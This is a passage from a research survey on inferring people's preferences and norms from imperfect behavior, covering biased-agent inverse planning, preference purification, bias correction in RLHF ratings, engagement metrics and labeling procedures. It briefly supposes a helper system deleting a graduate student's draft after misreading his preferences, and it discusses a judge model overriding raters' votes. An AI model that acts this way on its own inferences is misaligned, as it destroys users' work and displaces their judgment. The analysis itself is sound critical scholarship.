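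If the observer can't assume that the agent knows the facts, more explanations fit the agent's behavior. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and Beth's long route takes her past it. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model gives some probability to both explanations. The more firmly Beth believed that the shop was open, the more her route suggests that she likes noodles.

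In one example, an agent eats at the donut store in two of three episodes, but the model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she prefers the vegetarian cafe. In the second episode she took the long way round to the cafe, as a person avoiding temptation would. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inferred preference is for donuts and the second episode counts as noise. The 0.59 probability depends on the starting assumptions, and it rises if the observer initially considers very noisy choices less likely.

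Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same paths. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the neighborhood and had gone to the cafe twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people who weren't given this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. In the third, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% judged that the agent preferred the cafe.

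Evans and colleagues give that last figure a margin of 7 points and compare it with the model's 0.59. For 50 people who each answer once, the usual 95% margin is about 14 points, and with either margin the range includes an even split. The comparison is also loose, because the share of people who hold an opinion is different from one observer's confidence in it. The experiment does show that about half of the judges rejected the simple rule that people prefer what they choose most often.

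Agreement with human judges can't show that the judges were right, because the agents are drawings with no real preferences to check against. People who agree about Alice may only share the same assumptions about donuts, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

### Learning the planner from data

Anyone who writes a bias into the planner by hand risks choosing the wrong one. Shah and colleagues warn that an observer that explained the graduate student's late nights by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing at night for its own sake. A system trying to help him could then delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it.

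That requires other assumptions. One is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so that evidence from many tasks can be combined. This assumption doesn't rule out a planner that minimizes the negative of the true reward, so Shah and colleagues add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains a neural network to reproduce her policies in 7,000 tasks with known rewards. Then it holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain her policies in 1,000 new tasks. The second algorithm has no known rewards and assumes instead that she is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit her behavior. Without the initial training on simulated agents,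 the inferred rewards led to only 2.6% of the best possible score.

The tests used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids. One type was optimal, and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about the results of their moves, or underconfident about them. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured the share of the best possible true reward that these plans earned. The table gives averages calculated from their full results.

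| Planner used to infer rewards | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assuming optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Neural network, assuming Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Neural network, learned with some known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Neural network, learned without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal choice | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

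Among the neural networks, those that learned the planner did better on average than those that used either fixed assumption. But a network only approximates planning. For people who acted without noise, replacing the exact calculation with a network lost about 9 points, while learning their biases gained almost nothing over assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximating was much larger than the gain from learning biases, but their figures support this only for people without noise. The exact calculation did very badly on most of the noisy people because it allowed for almost no noise, and the researchers did not test an exact planner that allowed for more.

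*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) removes this obstacle by dropping the planner. It trains a network on behavior paired with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behavior. On the same grids, the network came close to the maximum for every type of person and matched or beat the earlier algorithm with known rewards in every condition.

It can also use behavior that doesn't attempt the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached toward the place where an object should go. A robot trained on the inferred rewards then scored 0.82 for moving the object close to its goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Consistent errors did little harm because the network could learn to reverse them, even when the arm always reached for the mirror image of the right spot.

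Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could have produced the behavior, weighted by their probability. No method can do better from behavior alone, but this average doesn't distinguish between people who behave identically. For the two gym visitors, the network would learn a blend of their rewards.

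The method also needs many labeled examples from people who err in the same way as the person it will later observe. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 situations whose reward the researchers knew from the simulator. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled situations in each, the score on a harder version of the object-moving task fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Because no simulator can provide the true rewards of smokers, somebody would have to collect many cases of people with habits and label each with what the person really valued. The network would then reproduce the labelers' view of habits.

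### What errors reveal, and what wrong models cost

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that human error, which can obscure people's values, can also reveal them. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the better option more often when the difference is larger, so the frequency of her mistakes indicates how strongly she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments rational behavior reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann-rational behavior reveals it completely.

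Systematic errors can help in a similar way. In one simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver has to merge into another lane, and an observer tries to work out which of four reward functions she has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so watching her yields only 0.004 of the 1.39 units of information needed to tell four equally likely possibilities apart. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will swerve off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and watching her yields about 0.70 units, enough to narrow four possibilities to two. In small random environments, Chan and colleagues found the same effect, at some strength of the error, for every type of error they tried except one based on loss aversion.

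The benefit depends on knowing how the person errs. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she never notices a larger one farther away. An observer that assumes Boltzmann-rationality will conclude that she values the two about equally. In the simulations, such mistakes often left the observer worse off than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. But an observer that knew the type of error and misjudged only its strength still did better in many cases than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality.

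Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study more generally how much error a slightly wrong model of a person can cause in the inferred reward. In the worst case, the error is almost unlimited. When actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they can always construct a hypothetical person whose behavior differs arbitrarily little from the observer's model but still leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. This person is unusually likely to choose the exact angles in the record and otherwise behaves as the model predicts. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be like this.

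They also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person's real behavior. A more accurate model therefore gives a tighter bound on the error. The condition roughly excludes people who come to like an option less as its reward rises. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding should not turn her toward vanilla. The constant can be large, and their bound on the gap in behavior can be loose too. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and an assumed discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.89, that bound is already about 3.6, too loose to be much use.

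Their experiments are more encouraging than that bound. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer that assumed expert play misjudged where they were trying to land, but its error shrank as its model of their play became more accurate.

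This seems compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that any error about discounting removes a guarantee of accuracy, because they consider the worst case over a very wide range of rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the right reward is identifiable and, in the game, infer only one number, the position of the pad. Everyone also agrees that the players wanted to land on the pad. There is no such agreement about the smoker's goal, so we can learn little about her from good results in the game.

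More recent work instead infers the bias when the goals are known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. Including an object in the picture takes effort, so drivers tend to leave out whatever doesn't affect their plan. Habit may also lead them to ignore certain things. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice, for example. From the paths of 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. This suggests that the biases that could do the most harm may be the hardest to detect. Hitting a parked car carries ten times the penalty of hitting a cone in the simulation, so even drivers who are inclined to overlook parked cars usually pay attention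 to them, and their behavior gives little sign of the inclination.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) apply these methods to language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Like Evans and colleagues, they infer preferences and errors together, but they include more kinds of error, among them discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. Their method predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning. But every compatible pair of planner and reward makes the same predictions, so better prediction can't prove that the method separates preferences from errors correctly.

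They have a partial check, because they had told each model what to care about, using 24 different profiles. The inferred priorities broadly matched those instructions, with some exceptions. People have no such instructions to check against, which may be partly why progress with them has been slow. Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

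### Is there a rational agent underneath?

All of these methods for inferring rewards assume that a person has a set of values and that something interferes when she acts on them. Many economists who study well-being make a similar assumption. They treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification and object that it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

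Alice's case shows why the objection matters for machine learning. At the start of her walk she prefers the cafe, but at the donut shop's door she prefers the donut. Evans and colleagues count the cafe as her preference because it has the higher value before discounting. But she doesn't miscalculate at the door, and she knows what is on sale. If there is no inner Alice who weighs all moments equally, the undiscounted values help to predict where she will eat but don't describe anyone's preferences. The same doubt applies to later work on chatbots, such as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which assumes that raters have true preferences that bias can obscure.

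In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) replies by separating three criticisms and questioning each: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying preferences that somebody has reconstructed for them. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that Hausman does not fully endorse purification, but argue that his defense also relies on an inner rational agent.

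*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a way to keep purification without the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An observer can notice that Alice's preferences conflict without supposing that a better reasoner is hidden inside her. This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. But it gives a learner no reason to favor the preference Alice has when she is still five steps away, because she would be equally consistent if she always preferred the cafe or always preferred the donut.

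Something else has to settle which way to correct her. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main approaches in economics differ in the axiom they use to get from the preferences people show to the preferences that should count. Some require that what is good for a person stay the same across contexts, while others rely on consumer sovereignty, the idea that people are the proper judges of their own good, but neither axiom is a finding about behavior.

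Calling a pattern of behavior a bias is therefore a normative assumption. A hyperbolic curve can describe someone's choices without implying that any of them is wrong. The researcher adds that judgment by deciding that the preference Alice holds in advance is the correct one. This is plausible for cigarettes, but it doesn't hold in general. A father might plan on Monday to spend Friday evening finishing a report, then play with his daughter instead when Friday comes. His preferences reverse just as Alice's do, and the same k might fit both. Many people would say he was right on Friday, but a system built to correct for hyperbolic discounting would steer him toward finishing the report.

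Some corrections need much weaker assumptions than others. If Beth walks to the noodle shop because she wrongly thinks it is open, almost everyone, including Beth, will agree that she made a mistake. A system could tell her that the shop is closed and see whether she changes course. This test wouldn't work for Alice, who already knew all the relevant facts when she went in for the donut.

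## Correcting for error in ratings and clicks

When a rater picks the worse of two chatbot answers, she may have misread one of them or fallen for a common fallacy. She may also hold a view that the developers don't share. The record contains only her pick, so developers who want to correct errors before training a reward model on the votes have to decide which votes are mistakes.

### What one β assumes about raters

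With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes a logistic one. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

If A and the other option have equal rewards, the probability of picking A is one half. With β = 1, the probability is 73% if A's reward is higher by 1 and 95% if it is higher by 3. Developers train a reward model by adjusting the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. If one rater in four picks A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 1/3, or about −1.1.

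Developers usually use the same β for every vote. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains that the size of this single β hardly matters, because it is only a unit of measurement unless something else fixes the scale of the rewards. The substantive assumption is that β is the same everywhere, which implies that raters are equally good at seeing every difference of a given size, whether in the spelling or in a subtle flaw in the reasoning. The more frequent choice also always counts as the better one, as with the smoker's habit.

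An even vote can therefore mislead. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) explains that a comparison can be hard either because the answers are about equally good or because the difference is large but difficult to notice. The standard formula treats both as small gaps in reward. Xing shows that this can put answers in the wrong order even when most raters are right about every pair. The invented numbers below follow the structure of his example. Answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. B and C share a plain style, so raters easily see which is better, but A is so technical that few can tell how good it is. Each pair gets 100 votes.

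| Pair | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 | 45 |
| A and C | 55 | 45 |
| B and C | 73 | 27 |

B gets 118 votes in total and A gets 110. When every pair has the same number of votes, the fitted rewards have the same order as these totals, so the reward model ranks B above A. More votes of the same kind would not change this ranking.

A's lead over C should equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, but in votes like these it doesn't. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models, Xing found more of this inconsistency than chance would produce. Uneven attention would explain it, but so might voters caring about different things in different comparisons. A shared taste for a familiar format or for short answers can be harder to detect, because it can raise the fitted rewards of those answers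 without creating any inconsistency. Xing also proves that votes alone are not in general enough to separate the reward from raters' attention and habits, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found in behavior.

One response is to measure how reliable each person is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does this in a calibration phase, where researchers tell people which rewards to pursue, ask for feedback based on those rewards, and choose the β that best fits the replies. This can distinguish careful raters from careless ones, but it only measures how well people apply a standard they were given.

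### Lowering β for votes that look biased

Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each vote its own β to address errors that most people make in the same direction. In a famous example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on their votes with a fixed β would learn to score the fallacious answer higher.

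In the new method, another language model acts as a judge. It estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the vote then gets

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around θ. A vote with β near zero counts as almost a coin toss, whatever the rewards are, so it barely affects the fit.

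Suppose three raters choose the fallacious answer about Linda and one chooses the correct answer. If k = 10, θ = 0.5, and the judge assigns D = 0.9 to each of the three fallacious votes and D = 0.1 to the correct one, then β is about 0.02 for each fallacious vote and 0.98 for the correct one. The table shows which reward gap in favor of the correct answer best fits the four votes, both for this judge and for less accurate ones.

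| Judge | β for the three biased votes | β for the unbiased vote | Fitted gap in favor of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 1) | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| Right about all four votes | 0.02 | 0.98 | +3.6 |
| Cannot tell (D = 0.5 for all) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Wrong about all four votes | 0.98 | 0.02 | −5.8 |

A judge that cannot tell the votes apart gives them all the same β, which rescales the rewards but leaves the fallacious answer ahead, and a confidently wrong judge makes the result much worse.

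Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to elicit biases. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29. For each question, they paired the correct or least biased answer with one that showed the bias. They then simulated raters who favored the biased answer by three votes to one. They trained a reward model on these votes, used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, and counted how often Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

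On CogBias, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. With a fixed β, the figure fell to about 1.7%, because the model had learned to copy the majority. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all did about equally badly, as expected if a common β is only a unit. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, against 9 to 10% with a fixed β. But the BRU test had only 21 questions, too few to show that the trained model was better than the untrained one.

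For CogBias, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which give a vote with D = 0.3 a β of about 0.95 and a vote with D = 0.5 a β of about 0.05. The method therefore nearly deletes the votes that the judge suspects. The judge needs to assess the answer, not just the question. When the researchers let β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. Every vote on a question then gets the same β, including the vote of the rare person who avoided the bias.

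The gains also depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 types of bias in CogBias where it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers had also checked the judge on 20 examples of each type and reversed its scores where it was consistently backwards. They needed known answers to those examples to tell which scores to reverse.

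These results are good evidence for the method where a bias is well understood and the question has a correct answer. They are weaker evidence about real raters, because every simulated error was a named fallacy that the judge was looking for. Contested norms also have no agreed answer to check the judge against. Suppose someone has promised to volunteer at a shelter for a year, dislikes it after eight months, and asks a chatbot whether to quit. Three out of four raters prefer the answer that tells her to finish the year. A judge might attribute this to the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because one has already invested in it. The raters might say that she made a promise. If the judge gave their votes D = 0.9, the reward model would learn a gap of +3.6 in favor of quitting, the same gap it would learn from ordinary votes if 97% of raters had favored quitting.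 The judge, or whoever chose it, would then have decided the moral question of whether she should keep her promise.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret votes only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people who have to decide quickly, but a chatbot doesn't need to inherit them, especially when its users may accept its answers without much questioning. This argument is convincing for Linda, where the laws of probability determine which answer is right. It is weaker for the volunteer, because experiments can show that people tend to stick with what they have started, but not that she would be wrong to do so. Nothing in the formula limits it to questions like Linda's, so developers would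 have to do that by choosing which votes to send to the judge.

### What raters believe about the agent

A rater can also reason well from a false belief. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a rater comparing two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff edge, and in the other, a longer road far from the edge. If she thinks the car drives perfectly, she will prefer the short road because it saves time. But a car trained on her preference may drive less well than she believed and go over the edge.

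Their model keeps the logistic formula but replaces the rewards with the advantages of the actions in each clip. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation. The rater calculates it assuming that the agent will afterwards behave as she expects. Ideally, she would judge by how well the agent can perform once trained, but nobody knows that precisely in advance.

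Dandekar and colleagues simulated the problem on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, where some agents made random moves. An agent that never moved at random averaged a score of 7.92 when trained on votes from a simulated rater who correctly assumed this, but only 3.47 when the rater assumed it moved at random half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time averaged −7.36 when the rater assumed the true rate and −8.45 when the rater assumed no random moves. Correct beliefs usually gave the best result, but an agent that moved at random a tenth of the time averaged 3.11 when the rater assumed no random moves and 1.47 when the rater assumed the true rate.

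They also ran an experiment with people. Participants first watched a video of a car driving well, a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, with no traffic violations in either. Those who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers kept 46 per group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

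Dandekar and colleagues focus mainly on how well the trained agent performs, but their finding also matters for learning norms. A vote for the slow road may mean that the rater disapproves of taking risks to save time, or only that she doesn't trust this car to drive near a cliff. A system that mistook distrust of the car for disapproval of the risk would learn the wrong norm, even though the rater had made no reasoning error for a judge to find.

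Their remedy is to show raters recordings of the current agent's behavior and update them as training proceeds. This is less paternalistic than reweighting votes, because raters get more information and still decide for themselves. But a developer could push the votes in whatever direction it liked by showing only the agent's best moments, so Dandekar and colleagues recommend choosing clips that represent the agent's actual behavior.

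### When more clicks mean less satisfaction

Online platforms have far more clicks than votes, and they often treat a click or a long visit as a sign that the user likes what she sees. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host could be more confident that she wanted more.

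Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a deliberate part. After each item, the deliberate part still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive part doesn't weigh any of this. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user goes straight on to the next one. For a user who visits the platform at all, this gives

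expected satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers the ones she views after she would rather have left. She foresees this and doesn't visit if her expected satisfaction is negative. The table gives examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Satisfaction per visit |
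|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too hard to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Visits of ten items can therefore mean that she is very satisfied or not satisfied at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with zero satisfaction. Engagement rises up to that point, and beyond it she quits. This happens even though the platform in the model is trying to make her happy, because it takes longer visits as evidence of success.

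Use and satisfaction can differ for reasons other than compulsion. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when a single short one would have taught her the same thing. Engagement is a good guide to satisfaction when little of the content is hard to stop and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether these conditions hold. If the user in the third row said that she had wanted five items but viewed eight, the platform could calculate that p was 0.75. It could then use a fairly small survey to learn how far to trust its much larger set of click data.

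Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the deliberate part's preferences as the user's real ones, much as Evans and colleagues counted the cafe as Alice's preference. Whatever the impulsive part enjoys therefore adds nothing to the user's satisfaction in the model.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared clicks with survey answers on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations.

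| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. On average, users said they wanted its selections only slightly more than the most recent tweets, and they wanted its political selections less. So clicks were some guide to what people wanted overall, but a bad one for politics. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the study covered only the top of each feed.

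Later work suggests that some kinds of clicks are better evidence of people's values than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. A user's ranking of values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts the user followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well. Replies matched them much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet code Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

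A platform could respond by giving replies less weight, much as Horter and colleagues give less weight to suspect votes. But the evidence about individual users' clicks covers only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch. Some replies also express agreement, so giving them all less weight would discount some genuine approval.

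### When stated preferences also mislead

If clicks are unreliable, a platform could rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

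These users may have been sincere, but wanting to read something is different from thinking people ought to say it to each other. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between tweets that a user wanted equally by favoring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The improvement came from a standard the researchers had added, which wasn't in the users' survey answers. The experiment also can't show what a platform could achieve by searching all its posts for civil ones from the other side, because it had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them selected for engagement.

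Sometimes the person has no settled view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of survey research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot based on what the wording brought to mind. In a 1964 study by Philip Converse, for example, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random replies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect unsettled views to be more common in abstract or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful, which is where developers most need to know what people endorse.

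One proposal is to check whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. In an analysis of two datasets of ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters were therefore not just adding noise that averages out, though the remaining raters weren't necessarily right. Someone torn about a hard case may give different answers on different days, and removing her makes the group look more certain than it is.

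Checking for consistency also can't reveal an error that people make every time. Most people who fall for the Linda question would probably do so again next week, so they would pass a test that removes people who change their answers. A judge trained to recognize fallacies might catch the error, but it wouldn't help with another problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. When developers ask which answer is more helpful, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can answer consistently and without any fallacy, but the reward model will still combine their answers as though they had all answered the same question. Changing β cannot fix this because the question itself is ambiguous.

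## How the question put to labelers changes the norm learned

A more precise question would remove some of that ambiguity, but developers still have to decide what to ask about. Suppose they are building a system to enforce an apartment building's ban on large dogs. They could ask people whether the dog in a photograph is large, or they could show them the ban and ask whether the dog breaks it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people answer these two kinds of question differently, even though the answers should match because the ban covers only large dogs.

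### Two ways to reach a verdict

The researchers invented four codes, each of which forbids three things, and collected 2,000 photographs or online comments for each code.

| Code | What breaks it | Extra violations when people judge only the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
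| Meals in a school | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

One group of workers, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, never saw the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a single yes as a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues call the resulting verdict a descriptive label. A second group read the code and said directly whether the item broke it, which gives a normative label. They then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labeled each item under each procedure, and nobody used both procedures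 for the same code.

Computing verdicts from facts seems sensible, and developers do it. Balagopalan and colleagues cite software that checks the dress code on construction sites and software that supervises online exams.

### How far the verdicts differ

Under all four codes, the computed verdicts contained more violations than the direct ones. If we ignore direction, the share of labelers who found a violation differed by about 10 points per item for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Chance accounts for some of this, since two groups of 20 drawn from an evenly divided population would differ by about 12 or 13 points on average even if they answered the same question. The differences in the table are better evidence because they keep their direction, so random differences tend to cancel out across items.

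The researchers also tested each item separately. The two procedures gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Such a test can flag up to 5% of items even when nothing differs, so the result for comments is not evidence of a gap on particular items. The share was 63.3% among contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the labelers disagreed with the rest about the facts. The researchers had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gaps might well be smaller in a sample with more clear cases.

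Even a difference too small to be statistically significant can reverse an outcome. Suppose 11 of 20 people describe a dog in a way that implies a violation, while 8 of another 20 say that it breaks the code. If a majority decides, the first procedure bans the dog and the second admits it. A difference of three people could easily be chance, so the dog would not count as significantly different, though it would if the split were 11 to 4. Conversely, if 19 of 20 people describe a meal in a way that implies a violation and 12 of another 20 say that it breaks the code, the difference is significant, but the meal fails under both procedures.

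A developer could require 14 votes instead of 11 before a computed verdict counts as a violation. That would admit this dog, but the gap varies between codes and between items, so the developer would still need some direct verdicts to find the right number.

Computed verdicts still differed from direct ones when a third group answered the factual questions after learning what they were for, such as judging whether a dog would suit a small indoor space. This group was included because people who see only the factual questions may lack context, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. The context made no significant difference to the factual answers for meals and dogs, but for comments it increased the share of significantly different items from about 4% to 10%.

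The way the answers were combined may also explain part of the gap, but not all of it. A computed verdict gives each labeler three chances to find a violation, so someone who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will wrongly flag about 14% of the items that have none of them. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they hadn't seen the code, and combining the answers can't explain that.

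### What a trained model learns from each label

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against direct human verdicts on new items. Under all four codes, the models trained on computed verdicts were less accurate and more often flagged items that people had cleared. The loss in accuracy matched that from adding 20 to 40% label noise or removing 50 to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to direct verdicts improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%, though the comment results varied considerably between training runs.

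A model is expected to do better when its training and test labels come from the same question, so the size of the drop in performance is more informative than its existence. An accusation is "false" here only if people asked directly would not have made it. Someone who thinks the listed features should determine what counts as a violation could reply that the model trained on direct judgments misses violations. The experiment shows that models learn different norms from the two kinds of label, and the choice between them depends on whose judgment the system should reproduce.

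### Why people are more lenient when they apply the rule

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people attach different costs to their errors. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a harmless mistake, but finding that it breaks the code could cost somebody a pet. Suppose a labeler thinks the dog is large with probability p, a false accusation has cost a, and a missed violation has cost m. She minimizes the expected cost by finding a violation only if

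p > a/(a + m)

The threshold is one half if both errors are equally bad, and two thirds if a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation. In the second case, a labeler who is 60% sure the dog is large will call it large but say it doesn't break the code. This fits the finding that close calls usually went in favor of whoever was being judged.

People may also give a rule-breaker the benefit of the doubt even when the facts are clear. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw report seven experiments in which roughly half of participants denied that a blameless rule-breaker had broken any rule, apparently to avoid blaming her indirectly. The photographs don't show that the owner was blameless, but a labeler might still imagine that the owner acted in good faith.

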